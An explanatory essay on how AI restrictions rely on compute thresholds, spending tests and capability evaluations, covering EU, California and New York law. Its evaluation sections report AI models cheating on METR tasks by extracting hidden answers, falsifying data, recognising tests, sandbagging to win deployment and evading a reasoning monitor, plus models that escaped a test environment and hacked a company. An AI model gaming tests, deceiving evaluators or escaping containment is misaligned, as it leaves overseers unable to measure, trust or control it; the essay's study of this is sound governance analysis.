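# Why restricting AI development depends on technical capabilities

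## What a restriction on AI asks of those who enforce it

A restriction on artificial intelligence is a binding limit on training, deploying or researching AI systems. Proposals range from a halt to all work on more capable systems to a rule about which customers may use a finished system. In every case, someone has to check whether companies and governments comply. People who work on AI governance disagree about how much of this checking laws, inspectors and informants can do, and how much requires measurements, software and purpose-built hardware.

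In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that society might need more time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

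The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter asked for preparation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they did not call for a change of pace now, and they would probably not have agreed on one. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. OpenAI and Anthropic were more receptive, and both welcomed work on the means of slowing down, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped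 a test environment and hacked another company.

### Training, inference and computing power

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what output it produces for a given input. Training sets the weights. In the first and longest phase, a program shows the model enormous quantities of text, compares the model's predictions with what comes next, and adjusts the weights a little after each comparison. Post-training continues with more selective material, such as examples of good answers, human ratings, or tasks with a checkable result. It can add abilities as well as refine the model's behavior. Inference means running a finished model, whether to answer a customer's question or to write code for the company that built it.

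Training and running an AI model both consist of arithmetic on specialised chips. One operation, such as multiplying two numbers, counts as one FLOP, and the size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of operations. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the precision common in training. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 of these chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The total is 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. To check that total, an outsider needs to know the number of chips, their type, how long they ran and what share of their peak speed they reached. The number of chips also doesn't show whether they were training a model or running one, since the same hardware can do both.

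Chips are nonetheless the best means regulators have of restricting AI. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat computing power as the main point of intervention. It is a physical input, and only a few dozen factories make the most advanced chips.

### Pauses, licences and deployment limits

A pause stops an activity for everyone it covers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the week after the letter, proposes a simple version. During the pause, AI companies may use their computing power only for inference for outside customers and must leave the rest idle. This preserves their revenue while preventing them from training models. The paper acknowledges gaps in the proposal. A company could generate training data in advance and store it for later, and its engineers could keep making inference more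 efficient.

Barnett and his co-authors describe one licensing scheme, *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti and colleagues proposed in 2024 to prevent superintelligent AI for two decades. Developers would need approval before starting a training run above a compute threshold, measured in FLOP. The scheme would also prohibit dangerous capabilities such as self-improvement and require developers to justify the safety of their systems.

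A deployment limit allows a model to exist but restricts who may use it, or for what. The United States has already imposed some limits of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials had concluded that its capabilities resembled those that had prompted the earlier restrictions.

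These legal categories do not correspond neatly to what happens on the chips, so Barnett and colleagues sort restrictions by the stage of a model's life at which they apply: training, inference or post-training. A rule can be perfectly enforced at one stage and useless at another. If a dangerous model already exists, a limit on new training runs comes too late to prevent it, and the authorities have to deal with inference, where misuse takes place and where a model might be doing AI research with little supervision. A comparatively small post-training run can also bring out new abilities in an existing model, and it may fall below a threshold designed for the large initial run.

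### The charge of solutionism

People often present pauses, licences and deployment limits as the institutional alternative to a technical fix, meaning a technology offered in place of social or political change. Suspicion of technical fixes predates this debate. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) use the term "solutionism trap" for the failure to recognise that the best answer to a problem may not involve technology.

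Selbst and colleagues wrote about research on fair machine learning, and their running example was software that scores defendants awaiting trial on the risk that they will not appear in court. A designer who starts from the score can add judges, police practice and poverty to the model step by step without ever asking whether the court should have a score. Selbst and colleagues argue that in two situations no amount of widening the model will help. In one, people contest the meaning of fairness or keep changing it, while code fixes a single meaning. In the other, the social setting is so complex that modelling it properly would take more information or computation than anyone has.

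Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, applied the idea to AI safety, particularly alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Pi (2025), in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, objects that closed circles of experts dominate the field's governance. In a March 2025 essay that recasts AI safety as an endless institutional struggle, Casper compares AI with nuclear technology. He argues that engineers have more or less solved "nuclear alignment", since reactors make power and bombs destroy cities when their users want them to, but that the danger of nuclear war remains because its causes are institutional. He would rather the field built government capacity, transparency and disaster preparedness. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, likewise wants alignment to complement political and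 institutional measures, not replace them.

Großmann and Casper reach this common ground from nearly opposite views. Großmann believes that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use. Casper, replying to a reader, thought it more likely than not that the field is already good enough at alignment. The reader had sensibly objected that high-containment laboratories exist because some people invented the containment equipment while others campaigned to make researchers use it, and that neither group was wasting its time. Casper accepted that such equipment is worth having, but he objected to the share of effort that AI companies and their allies devote to alignment.

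That exchange concerns tools that change how an AI system behaves. Tools for checking, such as a test of whether a model can break into a computer network or a meter on a data centre's power supply, let an outsider learn about the model without changing it. Someone who doubts that alignment will ever work can still want such tools, and Großmann himself calls for continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society. The distinction is not always clear, because some restrictions would themselves work by shaping the model. Barnett and colleagues include among their possible restrictions models that resist further training and models whose specification forbids them to help with AI research. These restrictions can be no more dependable than the methods used to shape the models.

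Selbst and his co-authors warned that a new instrument can lead institutions to favour whatever it quantifies, and this criticism also applies to checking tools. The AI Futures Project concedes a similar problem with its own proposed limits on computing power and capability scores. These limits are attractive because outsiders can verify them, but the pace of progress is an imperfect proxy for risk. Leaving requirements unspecified also causes problems. Andrus and colleagues point to the European Union's data protection law, which left requirements such as consent so vague that powerful companies were able to set their own standards before the law could catch up.

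### The argument in premises

The case that restrictions depend on technical capabilities can be set out as follows.

1. A restriction has no effect until someone applies it to particular cases: this company, this model, this building full of chips.
2. Applying it takes knowledge of what models can do, of how much computing power a developer has and where, and of what the developer is doing with it.
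3. Developers and rival states have reasons to withhold that knowledge.
4. Whoever applies the restriction therefore needs means of obtaining the knowledge that do not rest on the other side's word.

The first premise is mostly beyond dispute. The second is truer of some rules than of others. Officials could not have held back GPT-5.6 without a finding about its capabilities. The pause described above requires no such finding, but it does require evidence that the inference is genuinely for outside customers. A moratorium on making new AI chips would require even less knowledge. Barnett and colleagues argue that rival states could easily check one, because chip factories are large, expensive and fragile. A government can thus choose a rule partly for how little it has to know, but the rule will be less selective, as a halt to chip production would also hold back a great many harmless uses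 of AI.

The motives behind the third premise are familiar. Companies guard their methods from competitors, and they know far more about their own research than any regulator does. The AI Futures Project expects that some might deliberately make their models underperform on tests to avoid tighter limits, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this. States also have military secrets to protect. Some developers will want to be open, particularly if openness helps to bind their rivals, but they will need a way to prove what they say. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* therefore recommends checks on narrow claims, which would let a party prove one fact without revealing its weights, training data or customer records.

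### Whether the means must be technical

The four premises establish a need for verification, the process by which one party finds out whether another is keeping a rule. Enforcement includes verification and everything else that makes the rule hold, such as penalties and physical prevention. For example, an auditor who discovers a forbidden training run has verified a breach, and enforcement also includes the fine that follows or a switch that cuts off the chips.

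Large penalties can partly make up for weak verification. In the simplest model of deterrence, a company that cares only about money obeys a rule when the chance of detection times the penalty is greater than the gain from cheating. If secret training is worth $1 billion and inspectors would catch it one time in ten, the penalty has to be above $10 billion. This approach works less well between states, because no court can reliably impose such a sum on them, and it fails altogether if the harm is irreversible and the fine is imposed only afterwards.

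Enforcers can also learn what a company is doing from its engineers, so the premises don't establish that verification must be technical. The AI Futures Project suggests that, with harsh enough penalties, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers could be enough to verify how companies divide up their computing power, although it would prefer auditors with extensive access. It also maintains that the US government could require American companies to pace their work today, with essentially no further preparation. *Pacing the Frontier* claims that the world lacks the tools, which is in tension with this view, but its signatories were considering the whole frontier, including other countries, while the AI Futures Project was writing about one country with its own courts and labour law.

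Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in what such tools are thought to prove. It says they might prove, for example, that certain chips are running only inference, or that the model on them is the one that passed an agreed test. Even Amodo would use them alongside whistleblowers, audits and intelligence.

Barnett and colleagues provide the closest thing to an inventory, grading 35 possible measures by technological readiness. Fifteen rate as high, including whistleblowing, espionage, compulsory reporting and periodic inspections of data centres. Eight rate as low, most of them functions built into chips, software or the models themselves. The human methods score well, but a high grade means only that no technological hurdle stands in the way, not that a spy or an informant would find out much. The group works at the Machine Intelligence Research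 Institute, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and calls the grades preliminary. It also found that most of the plans for a halt it examined rely on some measures from the low group.

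## Which developers and models a rule covers: compute and spending thresholds

A restriction has to state which developers and models it covers before anyone can check whether they comply. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have all started from training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. They use it as a stand-in for the capabilities that concern them, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

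The reasons for using training compute as a stand-in are mostly practical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, since it has to plan the run and pay for it. Capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test, and user counts until people are using it. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company can confirm how much computing took place without seeing the model's design or data. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and most small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final run costs about $7 million for 10<sup>25</sup> operations and $70 million for 10<sup>26</sup>, assuming a rental price for H100 chips that they call optimistic and leaving out staff and earlier experiments.

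The link between compute and danger rests on scaling laws, the patterns researchers have found in how a model's prediction errors shrink as training compute grows. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. Each of these correlations is loose, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk.

### Estimating the size of a training run

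The standard estimate of a language model's training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, the model multiplies by every parameter and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the factor of six.

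Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C = 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

That is above a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and well below one of 10<sup>26</sup>. With the 10,000 H100s of the earlier example, the run would last about 104 days. An auditor can compare the total calculated from the chips with the total calculated from the model's design. A developer that understated its training data would have to explain why its chips ran for more hours than the reported training required.

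Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and N in the formula should then count only that fraction. An outsider who knows just the model's full size will therefore overestimate the compute. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard method for measuring compute, but they doubt that the details matter much when the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. The choice of method will still matter to a company whose run comes out at 95 per cent of the threshold.

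### The thresholds in current law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since adopted the same threshold. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses this threshold, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Both states impose their strictest requirements only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

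The EU's threshold is ten times lower. *Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

| Law | Compute threshold | What counts towards it | Company test | Text or summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Cumulative computation used for training | None | European Commission |
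| California SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Original run and later training or fine-tuning | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | Davis Polk |

The tenfold gap has made a large practical difference. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and no known model exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>.

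A provider can contest the European classification. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it learns that the model will. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines call for evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

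The presumption thus puts the burden of measurement on the provider, which loses if its evidence is poor. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory passages, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. As the leading models improve, the provider of a model just above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold may find it easier to argue that its model has fallen behind them.

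Below the compute threshold, the burden falls on the Commission instead of the developer. The Commission may still designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but it has to find the model first. The criteria, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the compute figure to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests. The EU's AI Office has few staff and cannot evaluate every general-purpose model, so it needs a cutoff to decide which ones to examine.

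### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the yearly reduction from this algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 to 60. One estimate is about 3, another is about 6, and a third ranges from 16 to 60.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g every year, then after t years it is the original amount divided by g<sup>t</sup>. For a model that first took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, two years of progress give:

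- at 3 times a year, 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP
- at 6 times a year, 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

At Heim and Koessler's prices, the first of these runs would cost less than $800,000 and the second about $200,000, before any fall in the price of computing. The compute needed for a capability that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would fall below the European threshold in 2.1 years at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster one. At the highest estimated rate, it would fall 3,600-fold in two years. A regulator who wanted to lower the threshold on a fixed schedule would not know whether to divide it by 9 or by several thousand every two years.

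It is unclear whether the threshold should go down. Barnett wants to prevent models that are dangerous in absolute terms, which requires lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise it. Cheaper computing brings smaller developers within scope, and experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless. A law aimed at whichever models are most advanced would also have to raise its threshold, because the largest training runs keep growing.

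Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, so that "frontier model" keeps applying to models at the frontier of development. The legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may be needed then. The European Commission can itself amend the threshold in the EU AI Act, which lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as grounds for doing so.

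According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a draft of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. This definition would have kept pace with algorithmic progress, but developers would have had to forecast their models' benchmark scores to know whether the law applied. The legislature replaced it with a fixed number of operations and a cost threshold. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he doubted that computations and cost were the right basis for regulation.

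### More capability from the same training

Developers can also make a model more capable in ways that add little to its training compute, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three. The model can use more compute on each question, by reasoning at length or sampling many answers. Developers can build software around it, known as scaffolding, that gives it tools and a lasting memory. They can also compress a capable model until it runs on consumer hardware. Ansari observes that the thresholds in the EU Act and the revoked executive order do not mention inference. California's definition likewise lists only forms of training. The EU does count one kind of inference, since Recital 111 includes generating synthetic data, which is text that one model produces to train another.

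Ansari describes a hypothetical capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but might take only 10<sup>24</sup> with enough compute at inference. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is normally efficient usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. They caution that these estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings.

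The extra computation recurs with every answer, so a company with millions of customers will often do better to train a larger model. But a group that wants only a handful of answers, say on how to get into one particular network, can use a thousand times the usual computation for each. Barnett adds that if dangerous results need a great deal of inference, only large clusters may be able to supply it, in which case a government that monitors large clusters would already be monitoring the hardware involved.

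Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to detect from outside. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it can reduce training compute by up to tenfold, and they want regulators to adjust for this. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would then count as 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> and come under the European presumption. The regulator would have to know that the developer had used a larger model's outputs, which counting chips does not reveal. JD Supra, a legal publisher, reported that New York's law originally covered distilled models directly if their compute cost more than $5 million. California's law had no such provision, and New York's amended definition follows California's, in the wording given by IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

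Specialists disagree about whether to count the compute used for fine-tuning, a form of post-training. Heim and Koessler would count only the initial run. They found that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. Many companies also fine-tune the same model, so measuring every version would be a heavy burden. But they also report that enhancements after the initial run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting once fine-tuning exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute. California and New York count all of it. That looks like the better choice now, because developers put reasoning models, which appeared after Heim and Koessler wrote, through extensive reinforcement learning.

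Even if all the compute is counted, the rules leave out some companies that modify models. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, computing power above the threshold. That definition seems to exclude a firm that uses a short training run to bring out a dangerous skill in a model whose weights another developer has published. New York's law also excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

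### Covering companies by revenue or research spending

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed entity-based regulation, in which a rule applies to the company that develops AI rather than to each model. Such a rule can cover companies based on their size or research budget. This deals with several of the loopholes above, because a large developer is still covered if it distils a model or lets it reason for longer.

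New York first defined a large developer by what it spent on compute, with tests of $5 million for a single model and $100 million in total. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the March 2026 amendment replaced both spending tests with a $500 million revenue test. A developer still has to cross the compute threshold before its revenue matters.

Anthropic (2026) combined the two kinds of test in its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, a proposal written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover developers that build models taking more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rule would apply to Anthropic but not to its smaller competitors. An agency would review the criteria at least annually, and Anthropic suggests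 that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

The spending test matters for developers that have raised a lot of money but have little revenue. Suppose such a company spends $2 billion a year on research, has no revenue and has trained the model in the worked example, at 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European presumption and Anthropic's test would both cover it, but neither state law would. If its next model exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the state laws would apply, but without their heavier duties. Suppose instead that a company with $100 million in revenue and a modest research budget distils an equally capable model with 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It would fall below all of these thresholds, and only a European designation could cover it.

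Money is easier for outsiders to check than computation, because auditors already examine company accounts and tax authorities investigate false ones. Anthropic's version would be harder to check, because it counts only revenue from AI and research spending on AI. A conglomerate that uses AI throughout its search engine and advertising business would have wide discretion over how much of its income to count as AI revenue.

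Compute figures come first from the developer. A cloud company can confirm them if the chips are rented, but if the developer owns its data centres, someone would have to inspect its records or meter its hardware. Financial tests can replace some technical measurement where courts and auditors can examine a developer's accounts, but a state laboratory may have no revenue and may publish no accounts. These tests are therefore far more useful for domestic licensing than for an agreement between rival governments.

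### A filter for scrutiny or a line for prohibition

Heim and Koessler answer most of these objections by arguing that a compute threshold should only select models for closer scrutiny. Crossing it should trigger light duties such as notification and testing, and the test results should determine which more burdensome safeguards the developer needs. They cite precedents outside AI. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act identifies very large online platforms by a threshold of 45 million monthly users.

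This is a good defence against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since the developer of such a model only has to do some paperwork and a round of tests. It is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, which get no closer scrutiny unless someone has another reason to look. The system also depends on the quality of the second stage, because a regulator that examines the right models may still reach the wrong decision about them if the capability tests are unreliable.

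A pause cannot be defended in the same way, because the compute threshold becomes the rule itself instead of a filter. In the regime that Barnett analyses, governments prohibit every training run above the threshold. This blocks harmless models above it and allows dangerous ones below it, and more of those dangerous models become possible each year as training grows more efficient. The regime would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. To enforce that restriction, a regulator would have to know what researchers are working on, which it cannot learn from a count of operations.

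## Measuring what a model can do

A compute threshold can identify models for closer examination, but it cannot show whether a particular model is dangerous. For that, a rule needs a capability trigger, which takes effect when testers find that a model can do a specified harmful thing. Whoever designs the trigger has to name a harm, choose tasks that represent it, elicit the model's best performance on them, compare the score with a cutoff, and specify what happens when a model crosses it.

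### From a named harm to a score

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, sets out these steps for biological weapons. The definition of harm comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules on dangerous capabilities, which class a model as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. Testers can't ask novices to make a weapon, so they need a substitute. OpenAI assumes that novices mainly lack laboratory know-how, especially the unwritten kind that lets a biologist work out why an experiment failed. It therefore tests the model with four sets of troubleshooting questions and sets a threshold for each based on how human experts perform.

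| Test | Questions | Source of the line | Line | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | About the 80th percentile of 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 108 | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | The experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
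| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra's result on the tacit knowledge test depends on how testers treat refusals, because safety training leads the model to decline many questions about dangerous biology. It answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, well below the line. OpenAI then counted 16 refusals and partial answers as correct, which raised the total to 54. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its own scores, and by that method the result would be 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent. Both corrections put Astra above the line. For its higher biological threshold, called "Critical", OpenAI avoided the problem by testing a version of the model without the training to refuse.

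Astra exceeded three of the four lines, and OpenAI classified it as High. This classification led to safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers and a separate access programme for vetted biologists. OpenAI describes the classification as precautionary. Two of the tests may no longer distinguish between strong models, and studies of what people achieve in a laboratory with the model's help could still change the conclusion.

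The link between the questions and the harm is the least certain part of this procedure. A model that troubleshoots as well as a good virologist may or may not make a novice dangerous. The thresholds for the Critical tests are even less certain, because no human score marks the point at which a model could help an expert design something new. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary. It set them after internal discussion and, for most of them, a survey of 14 outside experts.

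### What a failed test proves

A model that completes a task is able to do it, but one that fails may still have the ability if the testers didn't find the way to bring it out. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different supporting software might improve them.

The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to whether a model succeeds. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt. The probability that testers see no success in 20 attempts is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82 per cent. The probability that an attacker who makes 500 attempts succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99 per cent.

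A rule that permits a model because it failed a test of dangerous ability assumes that nobody will ever get more out of the model than the testers did. But after release, far more people will try, and they will have months instead of days. Restricting a model because it passed doesn't require this assumption, since the testers saw the ability themselves.

The clearest recent evidence of how much the set-up matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, although the benchmark does not measure danger. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official software. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when the software around it retained its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations.

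ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, then tested Astra both ways. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored at most 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. With OpenAI's own memory features it scored 99.9 per cent, and the run cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. With those features, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when its reasoning was switched off.

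ARC Prize now publishes both figures because they measure different things. The standard software compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the other set-up measures what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A regulator worried about danger should care more about the higher figure, since customers and attackers will have those tools too. Comparing scores across the two set-ups is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found this mistake in a widely repeated comparison, which the outlet had also printed, between Astra's 99.9 per cent with its developer's tools and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard software. When both models used the standard software, Astra's lead was about eightfold instead of nearly thirteenfold. If a law specified a score on this benchmark but not the software, the choice of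 software could change Astra's result by 37 percentage points.

### When a success is misleading

A score is a lower bound only if the model solved the tasks as their designers intended. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could not rely on this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, records how consistently the model finishes each one, and calculates the time horizon from the results.

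Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways. For each result, the last column below shows whether Sol would need a licence under an imaginary law that requires one for models with a time horizon above 40 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Licence needed above 40 hours? |
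|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting the cheating attempts as successes pushed the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

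How to score cheating depends on the harm a rule is meant to prevent. For a rule about models that can carry out long engineering projects, cheating counts as failure because the model didn't do the work. The resulting score may still be too low, since the model might have succeeded without cheating. For a rule about hacking, breaking into the hidden parts of a test is evidence of hacking skill. METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks.

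Tests also contain ordinary mistakes. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly because some versions of the model could tell from the name of a software variable how many answers were correct. In a cybersecurity test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different, published one that it remembered. OpenAI suspects that such recall inflated Astra's perfect score on that benchmark. Faulty answer keys tend to lower scores and leaks tend to raise them, so a regulator can't correct for such mistakes by always adjusting scores in the same direction.

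### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It doesn't distort a capability score if the model still performs as well as it can. But it undermines tests of behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its users, because a model that behaves well when it detects signs of a test may behave differently in real use. A licence that requires proof of safety will usually depend on tests of both capability and behaviour.

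A model may be able to tell tests from real use but not do so unprompted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined both the ability and the tendency in four models for Britain's AI Security Institute. The main figures for Astra come from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose findings OpenAI published in the system card. Apollo had three days to test a near-final version for deception and sabotage in six simulated settings. On two of those days, it could read the model's chain of thought (the written reasoning that precedes an answer).

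In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17 per cent of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 per cent of 100 runs. But in 41.1 per cent of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6 per cent of samples. Apollo concluded that, given so much awareness of being evaluated and so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

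Apollo's conclusion covered only what three days of tests for deception and sabotage could establish. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI risk, went further, telling its audience that the testers couldn't tell whether Astra was safe and that OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had other evidence. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The gap remained when OpenAI left out the cases in which either model mentioned a test. That is moderately reassuring, although the models could have recognised a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

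A model that believes it is in a test can still cause harm. The AI Security Institute, which also tested Astra, cites earlier security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated, then went beyond their instructions.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is the greater worry for a capability trigger. A developer could train a model to underperform, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. A model could also underperform on its own. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers have caught models deliberately scoring low after the models inferred that a high score would prevent their deployment.

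OpenAI tested whether Astra could underperform when told to. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent, which would move it below a threshold set at 80 per cent. When the researchers also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about what it would do unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably.

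### The classification of Astra as Critical in cybersecurity

In 2026, one model performed well enough to trigger restrictions. OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It tightened security around the model and paused any work that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in the system card, dated 3 September.

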